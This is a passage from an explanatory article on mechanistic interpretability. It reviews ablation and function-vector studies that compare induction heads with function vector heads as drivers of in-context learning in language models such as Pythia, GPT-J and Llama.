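| Llama 2 70B, 6 tasks | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |
| GPT-J, 34 other tasks | – | 80.4 | – | 46.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, 34 other tasks | – | 93.0 | – | 74.2 |

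These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten proper examples, so the 57.5% for GPT-J means that the vector recovered a little over half of those correct answers. The results were similar without this filter.

Shuffled prompts are the easier test because they still show the format and the kind of answer, so the models got a third to a half of them right even without the function vector. On prompts with no examples, GPT-J's accuracy with the vector ranged from 83.2% for capitals to 19.7% for past tenses. The vector had little effect on a few of the other tasks, such as synonyms and film review sentiment. Many of the 34 other tasks are extractive, and the vectors improved accuracy on these as well, even though the researchers chose the heads using only abstractive tasks.

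The effect doesn't depend much on the format of the original examples. Across 20 other prompt formats with no examples, GPT-J averaged 40.0% accuracy with the vector and 6.2% without it. Todd and colleagues also added the antonym vector to ordinary sentences like "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means". The share of continuations that contained the antonym within five tokens rose from 0.3% to 67.7%.

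### Adding and replacing

The method of insertion seems to matter as much as the source of the vector. In the comparison with function vectors, adding GPT-J's average residual stream gave only 9.5% accuracy on prompts with no examples. Hendel and colleagues did far better with the whole residual stream, but they replaced the old one, and they chose the best layer for each model. (The two studies also used different tasks.)

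Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, compared the two methods in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, a newer open model. When the task was to pick out the negating word in a sentence, both methods reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen at the right layer. When the model had to mark which part of the sentence the negation applies to, accuracy was only between 0% and 50%, even though the test included only sentences that the model had handled correctly with ten examples. So some tasks that a model can learn from examples don't fit well into one vector of either kind. Task vectors generally did better on these harder tasks and in later layers. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that replacement erases whatever earlier layers have already computed for the wrong task, while an added vector has to compete with it.

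### What the vector contains

A function vector raises the probability of words that suit the task, but this seems to explain only part of its effect. When Todd and colleagues passed the country-capital vector straight to the model's final step, the most probable tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". They also built new vectors that matched only the 100 most probable words of each original. On prompts with no examples, the new vector for capitals reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original, and the one for antonyms reached 4.8%, compared with 48.2%.

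Antonyms are also evidence that adding the vector can't by itself turn a word into the answer. A single antonym vector $v$ works in both directions. If adding it to "big" gave "small", adding it to "small" would have to give "big" again, so $2v = 0$ and $v$ would be zero. Later parts of the network must therefore do the conversion. The effect of depth supports this. Function vectors work best in the early and middle layers, and on most abstractive tasks their effect drops sharply about two-thirds of the way through the network. A vector that only raised the probability of certain words should still work near the end.

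Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the examples combine in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. They computed a function vector for each prompt instead of averaging over prompts. They then let the last token attend to only one example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a weighted sum of these single-example vectors closely matched the vector from the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). Adding the sum to prompts with no examples reproduced most of the whole-prompt vector's effect. The FV heads also attended more to clear examples than to ambiguous ones, such as "Paris: Paris", which fits both copying a word and capitalising it.

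### The check in 12 models

Before comparing FV heads with induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt checked whether all 12 of their models have FV heads. In each model, they took the 2% of heads with the highest FV scores, about 20 in Pythia 6.9B, and summed their average outputs on a task. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled labels, added this vector at one third of the model's depth, and measured accuracy on 40 tasks with 1,000 new examples each. In most models, the vector restored most of the accuracy the model had with correct labels. This was true even in Llama 2 7B, where single heads have low FV scores, so heads with low scores can still work when their outputs are summed.

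The exception was Pythia 2.8B. Yin and Steinhardt guess that its heads are too small. Each head computes a short vector, which the output matrix then expands to the length of the residual stream. This short vector has 80 numbers in Pythia 2.8B but 128 in other models of similar size. Pythia 1B and 1.4B have large heads for their size (256 and 128 numbers) and had the highest FV scores. But the function vector also worked in GPT-2 XL, whose heads have only 64 numbers, and in Pythia 6.9B, which has fewer numbers per head relative to its parameter count than Pythia 2.8B.

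Hendel and colleagues successfully replaced the whole residual stream in seven models, including Pythia 2.8B, so that model does form a usable representation of the task at the last token. Probably either the top 2% of heads don't carry enough of that representation, or one third of the way through the model is the wrong place to add it.

### What the FV score leaves out

The FV score measures how much a head's average output helps restore a task in a prompt whose examples no longer demonstrate it. It doesn't measure how much the model relies on that head when the examples are intact. The model may not need the head then, because other heads may supply the same information. In some prompts, the head may even make the right answer less likely.

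A low score doesn't prove that a head is unimportant, either. In the list task from the first section, a head that copies the second word writes "piano" in one prompt and "window" in another. Its average over many prompts blends all those words, so it would do little to raise the probability of "piano". Induction heads also copy words from the prompt, so the score is likely to understate their role in extractive tasks. Because the replacement happens only at the last token, the score also misses heads that act at earlier tokens, for example by linking each label to its input.

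Heads that yield a working function vector can also be found without FV scores. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) ranks heads by how far their output on a task departs from a prediction based on the model's average attention between tokens. This method needs only one run of the model and no shuffled prompts, and its vectors transferred tasks about as well as those from the standard method. The two rankings may be largely the same, but a successful injection shows only that the chosen heads carry enough information to make the model perform the task.

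To find out which heads the model depends on, researchers have to remove them while the examples are intact.

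## What happens to few-shot accuracy when each kind of head is removed?

Yin and Steinhardt ranked the heads in each of 12 models by induction score and, separately, by FV score. They mean-ablated the top 1% to 20% of heads in one ranking at a time, then compared the model's few-shot accuracy with its accuracy when intact and when the same number of random heads were ablated.

### The models and the tasks

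Seven of the models are from the Pythia family (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four are from the GPT-2 family (117 million to 1.6 billion), and one is Llama 2 7B.

FV scores are computed from tasks, so testing heads on the same tasks would give those with high scores an unfair advantage. Yin and Steinhardt therefore randomly split the 37 tasks they took from Todd and colleagues, using 26 to score heads and 11 to measure accuracy. They added eight new tasks to the 11, for a total of 19 evaluation tasks. Four of the new tasks are variations on the old ones, such as capitalising the second letter of a word. The other four are "binding" tasks, in which the model has to keep track of which attribute belongs to which person or thing. Each evaluation task has 100 prompts, each containing ten examples and a query.

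The paper classifies only three of the 19 tasks as extractive: choosing the first item of a list, choosing the animal from a list, and finding the organisation named in a sentence. The average accuracy therefore mostly reflects tasks where the model has to produce the answer itself. Induction heads are less useful for these tasks, although they can still help with labels such as news topics, which will often appear in the examples. The tasks also differ a lot in difficulty. Pythia 6.9B is nearly always right when choosing the first of five items, but less than 30% of the time when naming a person's occupation.

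### How far the two lists overlap

Yin and Steinhardt treat the top 2% of each list as the model's induction heads and FV heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head is in both groups. In the other five, the overlap is between 5% and 15%.

These percentages depend on how many heads a model has, which varies from 48 to 1,200. The table lists the number of heads in each model. The last column shows whether the FV heads are deeper in the network on average than the induction heads, with the p-value from Yin and Steinhardt's t-test. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds had the same average depth.

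| Model | Heads | Heads in the top 2% | FV heads deeper on average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 1 | No test possible |
| GPT-2 (117M) | 144 | 3 | Yes (p = 0.05) |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 3 | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| GPT-2 Medium (345M) | 384 | 8 | Yes (p = 0.58) |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 8 | Yes (p = 0.05) |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 720 | about 14 | No (p = 0.85) |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | Yes (p = 0.44) |
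| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 8 | Yes (p = 0.08) |
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 1,200 | 24 | Yes (p = 0.68) |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | about 20 | Yes (p = 0.11) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | about 20 | Yes (p = 0.68) |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | about 20 | No (p = 0.83) |

If each list has three heads, a single shared head gives an overlap of 33%. No model has an overlap that high, so the four models with three heads or fewer on each list must be among the seven with no overlap. Five of the eight models with longer lists have at least one head on both. Two random lists of 20 heads out of 1,024 would share 0.4 heads on average, while an overlap of 5% to 15% means one to three shared heads. So the lists are mostly different, but in several models they share more heads than chance would predict.

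The connection is clearer in the percentiles. In most models, the top FV heads average around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and the top induction heads average about the same for FV scores. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place, so a typical induction head ranks well outside the top 20 FV heads but still has a higher FV score than at least nine-tenths of the model's heads.

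FV heads and induction heads differ little in depth. FV heads are deeper in nine of the 11 models where a test is possible, but the p-value is clearly below 0.05 only in Pythia 160M, where the test compares just three heads of each kind. The small difference makes it less likely that depth affected the ablation results.

### Ablation with exclusion

Because the scores are correlated, a list of induction heads will include some that also score high as FV heads, and a longer list will include more of them. Removing the heads on the list would therefore remove some of both kinds. Yin and Steinhardt handled this with what they call ablation with exclusion.

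In Pythia 6.9B, for example, removing 5% of the 1,024 heads means removing 51. Without exclusion, the FV heads removed are the 51 with the highest FV scores. With exclusion, the researcher goes down the same list, skipping any head that is also among the top 20 by induction score, until 51 have been collected. Induction heads are selected the same way, skipping any that are among the top 20 by FV score. The number of removed heads is the same with or without exclusion, so the results stay comparable with those for random heads. Yin and Steinhardt's published code has a switch that turns the exclusion on or off.

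The separation is only partial. A head that ranks fifth by induction score and 21st by FV score can still be removed as an induction head. When the list covers 20% of the model's heads, or about 205, many of them will be well above average on both scores.

### Few-shot accuracy after ablation

Yin and Steinhardt plot the accuracies as curves without printing the values, so the numbers here are approximate. The intact Pythia 6.9B answers about half of the queries correctly, averaged over the 19 tasks. The most damaging ablation lowers this to about 20%.

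Without exclusion, removing FV heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference was larger in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, and the effect approached that of removing FV heads as more heads were removed.

Yin and Steinhardt found a clearer difference between the two kinds of head after they added the exclusion. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top 2% of FV heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still lowered accuracy substantially, even when the top 2% of induction heads were kept. The earlier results, without the exclusion, were also consistent with both kinds mattering and FV heads mattering somewhat more.

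In Pythia 6.9B, the exclusion changes at most 20 of the 205 heads on the longest list, so a small group of heads must account for most of the extra damage in the first experiment. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that induction heads had seemed important mainly because some of them were also FV heads. They write that a model can do few-shot tasks with reasonable accuracy even without its induction heads, as long as it keeps its top 2% of FV heads.

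Yin and Steinhardt reach the same conclusion in the version published at ICML in July 2025, writing in the abstract that few-shot learning "is driven primarily by FV heads, especially in larger models". In the earlier preprint's abstract, they also wrote that the FV mechanism "ultimately drives" in-context learning, but they dropped this phrase from the conference abstract.

Pythia 2.8B's function vector failed to restore performance on the tasks, yet Yin and Steinhardt report no exception for this model in the ablations. If its FV heads matter as much as those of neighbouring models, it relies on them even though their average outputs don't sum to a working function vector.

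### What the exclusion can't settle

The comparison with random heads may slightly understate how much induction heads contribute. A random 20% of Pythia 6.9B's heads would include four of its top 20 FV heads on average, while the induction list with exclusion includes none. Yin and Steinhardt don't mention excluding FV heads from the random draws. If they didn't, removing random heads did some of its damage by removing FV heads, so equal damage from removing induction heads would mean that the induction heads contributed something. The problem is smaller with shorter lists, because a random 5% would include only one of the 20 FV heads on average.

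It is unclear whether heads that are both FV heads and induction heads matter because they carry information about the task or because they copy labels. Removing the other FV heads lowers few-shot accuracy, while removing the other induction heads mostly doesn't. This suggests that the shared heads matter because of the FV mechanism, but it doesn't rule out label copying.

The heads shared by both groups seem to matter a good deal in Llama 2 7B. The lowest accuracy in Yin and Steinhardt's plots for this model is around 20% when the ablations include these heads and more than 30% when they don't. Since removing FV heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, some of the drop from removing FV heads probably came from heads that also rank in the top 2% for induction. Excluding the shared heads reduces the apparent importance of both kinds, but much more for induction heads.

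### Does the gap grow with model size?

Yin and Steinhardt report that FV heads become more important relative to induction heads as models get larger. In Pythia 70M, the smallest model, the two kinds have similar effects, which isn't quite consistent with their statement elsewhere in the paper that FV heads matter more in all 12 models. They see the change with model size as evidence against strong versions of universality, the idea that different models learn the same mechanisms.

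Pythia 70M is weak evidence for such a trend. It has 48 heads, so the top 2% is a single head, and exclusion spares only that head. If it were a poor example of its kind, the exclusion would do nothing useful. The highest FV score in the model is only about 0.005, a tenth of the highest in Pythia 6.9B, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model may be too small for FV heads to form. Its intact accuracy is also below 15%, so ablation can't lower it much. Similar effects in this model may mean only that neither ablation could do much damage, and they don't show that small models rely on induction heads instead.

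Low accuracy is a problem for the other small models too. The intact Pythia 160M gets less than 30% of the queries right, while Llama 2 7B gets roughly 60% to 70%. Even if FV heads were responsible for the same share of few-shot accuracy in both, removing them would lower Llama's accuracy by more percentage points. Separating the two explanations would require dividing each drop by the accuracy the intact model gains from the examples, but Yin and Steinhardt plot raw accuracy.

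The head scores don't support the trend either. Yin and Steinhardt found no clear relation between model size and FV scores, and induction scores are similar in small and large models. The wider gap therefore doesn't correspond to higher FV scores or lower induction scores.

The result for induction heads is more reliable in the models above a billion parameters. Their few-shot accuracy is high enough for a drop to be visible, and removing FV heads does lower it. But Pythia 1B, one of the smaller models in this group, has only 128 heads, so keeping its top FV heads means keeping just three.

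### Other ways to remove the heads

Yin and Steinhardt also replaced the ablated heads' outputs with zeros and with other heads' outputs in Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, both with and without exclusion. They report that the findings held up, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of mean ablation. The three methods differ greatly in how much they disrupt any constant output that later layers may expect, so it would be surprising if general disruption had produced the same ranking each time.

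To control for depth, they removed random heads from one layer at a time, for layers 5 to 14. This control works only when few heads are removed. Each layer of Pythia 6.9B has 32 heads, so removing 3% of the model's heads takes nearly all the heads in one layer. At 20%, only 32 of the 205 random heads would come from the chosen layer, and the rest would come from other layers. A stricter control would match each removed head with a random head from the same layer, as Crosbie and Shutova did.

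### A second test in newly trained models

All 12 models had been trained by other people in the ordinary way. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained their own and asked whether the way a model acquires its depth affects which heads it relies on. They compared three designs:

- A dense model is an ordinary transformer, with separate weights for every layer from the start.
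- A depth-grown model starts with four layers. At intervals during training, the researchers copy four layers from the middle and insert the copies, until the model reaches its full depth. Each copy then trains independently.
- A looped model passes the text through the same block of layers more than once, and the weights stay shared throughout training.

For example, growing from 8 to 12 layers turns the layer sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 into 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. Kapl and colleagues call this variant LIDAS. They also tested a variant called MIDAS, which chooses the layers to copy slightly differently, but they didn't test it at the largest size.

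The models come in three sizes, with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters in the dense version. At the largest size, all three models apply 36 layers and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The looped model has ten layers, then a block of eight that it applies twice, then another ten, so it has only 28 different layers and about 2.45 billion parameters.

The grown and looped models gained more from context than the dense one. At the start of a text, both predicted tokens less well than the dense model. The grown model caught up at around the 1,000th token and then stayed ahead, while the looped model improved more than the dense model but never caught up. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grown model's lead over the dense model increased with the number of examples and reached about 7% with eight. The looped model also led the dense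 model, but its lead had nearly disappeared with eight examples.

Two experiments with small 12-layer models support the same conclusion. In one, the models had to infer the rules of an artificial language from strings in the context, and the grown and looped models predicted the allowed next symbols more accurately. The other used labelled handwritten characters. When each character kept its label throughout training, a model could either memorise the labels or read them from the context. The grown and looped models stayed better at reading new labels from the context, while the dense model became better at memorising.

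When the researchers reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that memorising was useless, the grown and looped models learned to use the context earlier than the 12-layer dense model, but so did a dense model with only four layers. Some of the advantage of growing may therefore come from starting with a shallow network rather than from the copying.

### Which heads these models need

For the ablations, Kapl and colleagues followed Yin and Steinhardt's procedure with some changes. They used 29 tasks to compute FV scores and the same 19 tasks to test the models, again with ten examples per prompt. They removed 1% to 20% of the heads, with exclusion. Models of the largest size have 576 heads, so exclusion spared 11 of the other kind. In the looped model, they counted each application of a shared head separately, so they could remove the first application and keep the second.

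They also scored the answers differently. They let the model generate up to five tokens and measured the overlap in words with the right answer (the F1 score). If the right answer is "New York" and the model writes "York", the F1 score is 0.67, because the word is correct but half of the answer is missing. Yin and Steinhardt's measure would mark the answer as either right or wrong.

In all three 3-billion-parameter models, removing FV heads lowered the few-shot score more than removing induction heads. A different group therefore found the same result in models with other training data and another tokenizer, and the result doesn't depend on the exact measure of accuracy. Removing induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference, as in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments.

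But removing a large share of the induction heads lowered the few-shot score more in the grown and looped models than in the dense one. The effect of removing FV heads relative to the dense model varied with the model's design and size. So the relative importance of the two kinds of head can differ even among transformers of the same depth trained on the same text.

Part of this has a simple explanation in the grown model. Its top induction heads ended training with higher induction scores than the dense model's, and its top FV heads with lower FV scores, so removing the same percentage of heads from both models would remove more of the induction mechanism from the grown one. This explanation doesn't apply to the looped model, whose induction scores ended close to the dense model's.

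The comparison between designs also needs more training runs. Kapl and colleagues trained one language model of each design at each size, and two runs of the same design might differ as much as two designs do. There is stronger evidence that FV heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot tasks, because this result appeared in all three large models and in Yin and Steinhardt's models.

The ablation method in the few-shot tests probably favours FV heads. Kapl and colleagues replaced a head's output only at the last token of the prompt and at the tokens the model generated after it. FV scores measure what a head does at the last token, so this ablation removes the same contribution used to identify FV heads. If an induction head helps the model process the examples at earlier tokens, it would still do so, and the experiment would not measure that effect.

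### Loss by token position

Kapl and colleagues also removed 9% of the heads, or about 51, and measured how much the loss increased at each position of texts up to 4,096 tokens long. Here they replaced the heads' outputs at every token.

Early in a text, but after the first few tokens, removing FV heads did more damage than removing induction heads. The damage from removing FV heads then stayed roughly constant, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. Removing induction heads eventually did more damage in the grown and looped models, but in the dense model removing FV heads remained more harmful even for late tokens.

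Induction heads matter more for the token-loss difference in the dense model too, because equal changes in loss at both positions cancel out. As an invented example, if removing FV heads raised the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the token-loss difference would stay the same. If removing induction heads raised the loss by 0.1 nats at the 50th token and 0.2 at the 500th, the difference would shrink by 0.1, even though the model would predict both tokens better than it does without its FV heads. A head with a small effect on the token-loss difference can therefore still matter for ordinary text.

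During training of the 3-billion-parameter models, the few-shot score rose while the token-loss difference fell, because the models improved more on early tokens than on late ones.

### Copying heads along with layers

Each layer of a grown model is either one of the original four or a copy of an earlier layer, so Kapl and colleagues could trace every head in the finished model back to a head in the four-layer network.

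They did this for the 12 heads with the highest induction scores in the grown 3-billion-parameter model. These 12 descend from four ancestors. Two of the four, both in the third layer, already had high induction scores before the first growth step, and ten of the 12 heads descend from them. The other two started with low scores, and their induction behaviour developed later.

The timing fits the 2022 finding by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In this model's published schedule, the first growth step came after about 6.5 billion tokens. Induction heads had probably formed by then, so the researchers copied working heads into the new layers. Early growth steps disrupted the heads' induction behaviour, but it recovered quickly with further training.

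In the finished model, strong induction heads appear at the same place within layers that are a multiple of four apart. The looped model has a similar pattern across the two passes through its shared block, but the dense model does not. The pattern alone doesn't show that all the copies are useful. Testing that would require removing all the heads descended from one ancestor as a group, but the ablations removed heads by rank.

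FV heads were also copied as the model grew, but less than induction heads were. The 12 heads with the highest FV scores in the grown model descend from eight ancestors, two of which account for six of the 12. FV heads emerged later in training than induction heads, after the model had already gone through some of its growth steps, so fewer steps remained in which they could be copied.

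## Why did earlier studies credit induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt give three explanations for the disagreement. Earlier researchers measured in-context learning by token loss, which tracks few-shot accuracy poorly. They didn't control for heads that rank high on both induction and function vector scores. And some ran ablations only in small models. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure mattered most.

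Not all three explanations apply to every study. Olsson and colleagues measured token loss, and they ablated heads only in small models. Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, so of the three, only the overlap between the two kinds of head could explain their result.

### Token loss after ablation

Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations, measuring the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy. They used 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public text collection, and when ablating one kind of head, they left the top 2% of the other kind intact. In the eight of their 12 models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did. Removing FV heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy. Kapl and colleagues later found the same pattern in their own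 models.

This is good evidence for the first explanation, because the models and the rule for choosing heads stayed the same and only the measure changed. Induction heads do matter more for token loss, so a researcher who looked only at that measure would have concluded that they were the more important heads.

The two kinds of head affect token loss more similarly as models get larger. Yin and Steinhardt don't say whether this is because induction heads come to matter less or FV heads more. They also write that FV heads strongly influence few-shot accuracy "but not token-loss difference". This oversimplifies their results, because the gap in token loss is narrower in the largest models, where FV heads stand out most on few-shot tasks.

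In models below 160 million parameters, neither kind of head affected the token-loss difference much more than random heads did. This fits poorly with Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads mattered in small models, because these models are the closest in size to theirs. Their small models had at most 72 heads, in six layers of 12, and Pythia 70M has 48.

The methods differ enough that both results could be correct. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time and held the attention patterns fixed. Yin and Steinhardt removed groups of heads. In Pythia 70M, 20% of the heads is about ten, so removing that many at random probably does a lot of damage too. Olsson and colleagues got their clearest results in models without MLPs, whereas all 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt studied have them. In Olsson and colleagues' four-layer model with MLPs, the effects of individual heads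 stood out much less than in any of their other models. Nobody seems to have reconciled the two results directly.

### Why ordinary text favours copying

An induction head can search more earlier tokens as a text goes on, from 49 at the 50th token to 499 at the 500th. Names, technical terms and set phrases recur, so a larger share of late tokens complete a phrase that has already appeared. When Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the Harry Potter passage before and after induction heads formed, most of the changes were at repeated tokens.

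Copying alone could produce a token-loss difference as large as the one Olsson and colleagues measured, even if most tokens can't be predicted by copying. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 4% of tokens complete an earlier phrase at position 50 and 20% do at position 500, and that induction heads lower the loss on each such token by 2.5 nats. They then lower the average loss by 0.1 nats at position 50 and by 0.5 nats at position 500. This adds 0.4 nats to the token-loss difference, which is about the total that Olsson and colleagues found.

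By contrast, a head that carries information about the language or the type of document helps at both positions, so the subtraction removes most of its contribution. FV heads may do something like this in ordinary text. This is a guess, but it would fit Kapl and colleagues' finding that the damage from removing FV heads stays roughly constant throughout a text.

Few-shot prompts also tend to be short. In the plain format of the country-capital prompt, ten pairs take up only about 40 tokens, so the model has identified the task before the 50th token, where the token-loss difference starts. Olsson and colleagues observed that before induction heads form, a model's loss largely stops improving around the 50th token, and that once they have formed, it keeps falling beyond that point. Induction heads therefore help most between the 50th and 500th tokens.

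Olsson and colleagues also compared the last token of an 8,192-token context with various earlier tokens, and the amount of in-context learning still differed only slightly between their large models, so their result probably doesn't depend on using positions 50 and 500. But choosing other positions doesn't solve the problem, because each version still averages the loss over ordinary text, where worked examples of a task are rare and repetition is common.

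Yin and Steinhardt's published code saves the loss at the 50th token, the loss at the 500th token, and the difference between them. Anyone with the hardware can therefore check whether removing FV heads raises both losses by similar amounts.

### Heads that rank high on both scores

The second explanation concerns few-shot accuracy. Suppose that removing an FV head lowers a model's accuracy by 8 points, and removing any other head lowers it by 1 point, whatever that head's induction score. Suppose also that two of the five heads with the highest induction scores are FV heads.

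| Five heads removed | FV heads among them | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest induction scores | 2 | 19 points |
| Random heads | 0 | 5 points |
| Highest induction scores, skipping FV heads | 0 | 5 points |

In this invented model, two heads produce the whole effect, and induction contributes nothing special. But a researcher who has only the induction scores sees only the first two rows. The drop is almost four times as large as in the random control, so induction heads seem to matter a great deal.

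Yin and Steinhardt ran ablations with and without excluding the heads that appear on both lists, and the results followed this pattern in models above a billion parameters. They also found that the lists of induction heads and function vector heads share more heads as they get longer, so the confound grows with the number of heads removed.

"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" cites two earlier studies, one by Crosbie and Shutova and one by Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, as having shown that removing induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy. Bansal and colleagues never removed induction heads as a group, so their study doesn't really show this.

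The overlap between induction heads and function vector heads could explain Crosbie and Shutova's results only if it involved very few heads. Removing the ten or so heads with the highest induction scores, about 1% of the total, greatly reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy. On ordinary classification tasks with the labels "Foo" and "Bar", removing 3% of heads reduced accuracy no further than removing 1%. The heads responsible must therefore be among those first ten or so.

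In Yin and Steinhardt's models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score had at most about three heads in common. If Llama-3-8B is similar, one to three heads would have to account for most of the drop. This is possible, because three of the ten strongest FV heads that Todd and colleagues found in GPT-J also had high induction scores. But confirming it would require FV scores, which Crosbie and Shutova didn't compute.

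### Model size

Model size is the weakest explanation. Olsson and colleagues didn't measure few-shot accuracy in their ablations, so they had no finding that induction heads drive it in small models to extrapolate to large ones.

The smallest of the 12 later models don't fill the gap because their few-shot accuracy is too low for an ablation to reveal much. Yin and Steinhardt list size as the third explanation, but in their conclusion they attribute the earlier misconceptions only to the measure and the overlap.

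Model size does explain why it was risky to extend the 2022 hypothesis from small models to large ones, as Olsson and colleagues warned.

Model size can't explain Crosbie and Shutova's result, because both of their models were larger than any of Yin and Steinhardt's. If induction heads lose importance as models grow, they should matter less in the 20-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion one. Accuracy did fall less in the larger model on most tasks, but the two models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size.

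### Answers that the model can copy

The type of task may be needed to explain why earlier studies credited induction heads, though Yin and Steinhardt don't offer it as an explanation. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the model could copy every answer from the prompt, while most of Yin and Steinhardt's 19 evaluation tasks are abstractive.

Two other studies found large effects on tasks with a lot of repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on predicting synthetic token sequences and replaced the output of all their induction heads with zeros. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen non-induction heads had little or no effect.

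*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports ablations of the top 1% and 3% of induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. After seeing five or ten examples, the model had to label whether each input contained a pattern. Removing the heads lowered recall, the share of inputs with a pattern that the model labelled correctly. Results were mixed on inputs without a pattern, and a Qwen model showed the opposite trend from Llama.

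| Study | Task | Answer in the prompt? | FV heads spared? | Effect of removing induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Steinhardt | 19 tasks, mostly abstractive | Mostly not | Top 2% | Close to random heads above 1 billion parameters |
| Kapl and colleagues | The same 19 tasks | Mostly not | Top 2% | Smaller than for FV heads |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Letter and word patterns with arbitrary labels | Always | No | Usually much larger than random heads |
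| *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* | Synthetic token sequences | Yes, earlier in the sequence | No | Down to chance in the two smaller models |
| *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* | Pattern or no pattern | Always | No | Lower recall on inputs with a pattern |

Unlike Yin and Steinhardt's study, the studies that found large effects used tasks that allow copying and didn't exclude FV heads from their ablations. Either difference could explain the larger effects, and these results can't separate them.

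The obvious experiment is to run ablation with exclusion on Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published it. A researcher would compute FV scores for Llama-3-8B, remove the top induction heads except those also in the top 2% of FV heads, and see whether accuracy on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks still collapses. If it does, induction heads matter for few-shot learning when the answer is a label in the prompt, and Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion holds only for other tasks. If accuracy stays high, the overlap between induction heads and FV heads explains Crosbie and Shutova's result.

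Şahin and colleagues confirmed in their own models that function vector heads are causally important for abstractive tasks. This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt but doesn't show what happens on tasks where copying would work.

### Repetition inside the query

The letter tasks have another feature that favours induction heads. In the Repetition task, the input X H X H contains a repeated pair. At the second X, an induction head attends to the H that followed the first X. A random input such as Z E W F has no repeated letter for the head to match. The head's activity could therefore help the model recognise the pattern in the query itself, before it uses any labels.

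This would be neither label copying nor a function vector, but it is an inference that nobody seems to have tested. The drop in recall on inputs with a pattern is consistent with this inference. But recall on one class also drops if the model gives the other label more often, and the mixed results on inputs without a pattern leave open which explanation is right.

Repetition inside the query also can't be the whole explanation, because the word tasks have none. With five examples, Crosbie and Shutova found that removing 1% of heads from Llama lowered accuracy by 11 to 12.5 points on the two-label word tasks and only about 4 to 5 points on the letter tasks. With ten examples, accuracy fell more on the letter tasks than on the word tasks, partly because the intact model got almost every word query right and could weaken somewhat before making errors.

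### Recognising the labels or choosing the right one

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, asked what induction heads contribute when the labels are in the prompt. They used eight examples per prompt and seven classification datasets, including three that Crosbie and Shutova had used (SUBJ, SST-2 and RTE). Most of their reported results come from Llama-3-8B, which Crosbie and Shutova also used.

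They separate two parts of few-shot learning. Task recognition is working out which labels are possible, such as "positive" and "negative". Task learning is working out which label goes with which input. To score heads on each, they look at the directions in the residual stream that raise the logits of the labels. Let $a$ be a head's output at the last token, $P a$ the part of it that lies in the space spanned by the label directions, and $w_y$ the direction for label $y$. The two scores are

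$$\text{recognition}(a) = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \text{learning}(a) = \frac{\text{average over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

where $y^*$ is the right label. Take two labels with perpendicular directions of length 1, the right one first. A head whose output in this space is (3, 3) raises both logits by 3. Its recognition score is about 4.2 and its learning score is zero. A head with (1, −1) raises the right label and lowers the wrong one, so its recognition score is only 1.4 but its learning score is also 1.4.

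Induction heads scored high mainly on recognition. The top 10% by induction score ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning, which is where random heads would rank. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads mostly help the model recognise the set of labels and do much less to pick the right one. (They add that this echoes a strong overlap between induction heads and FV heads in Yin and Steinhardt's study, but that study found little overlap and only correlated scores.)

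This makes Crosbie and Shutova's result harder to explain. When they removed induction heads, accuracy fell almost to chance on several tasks. But their test depends only on which label gets the highest probability. A head that raises "Foo" and "Bar" equally can't change which label that is, so removing it shouldn't lower accuracy.

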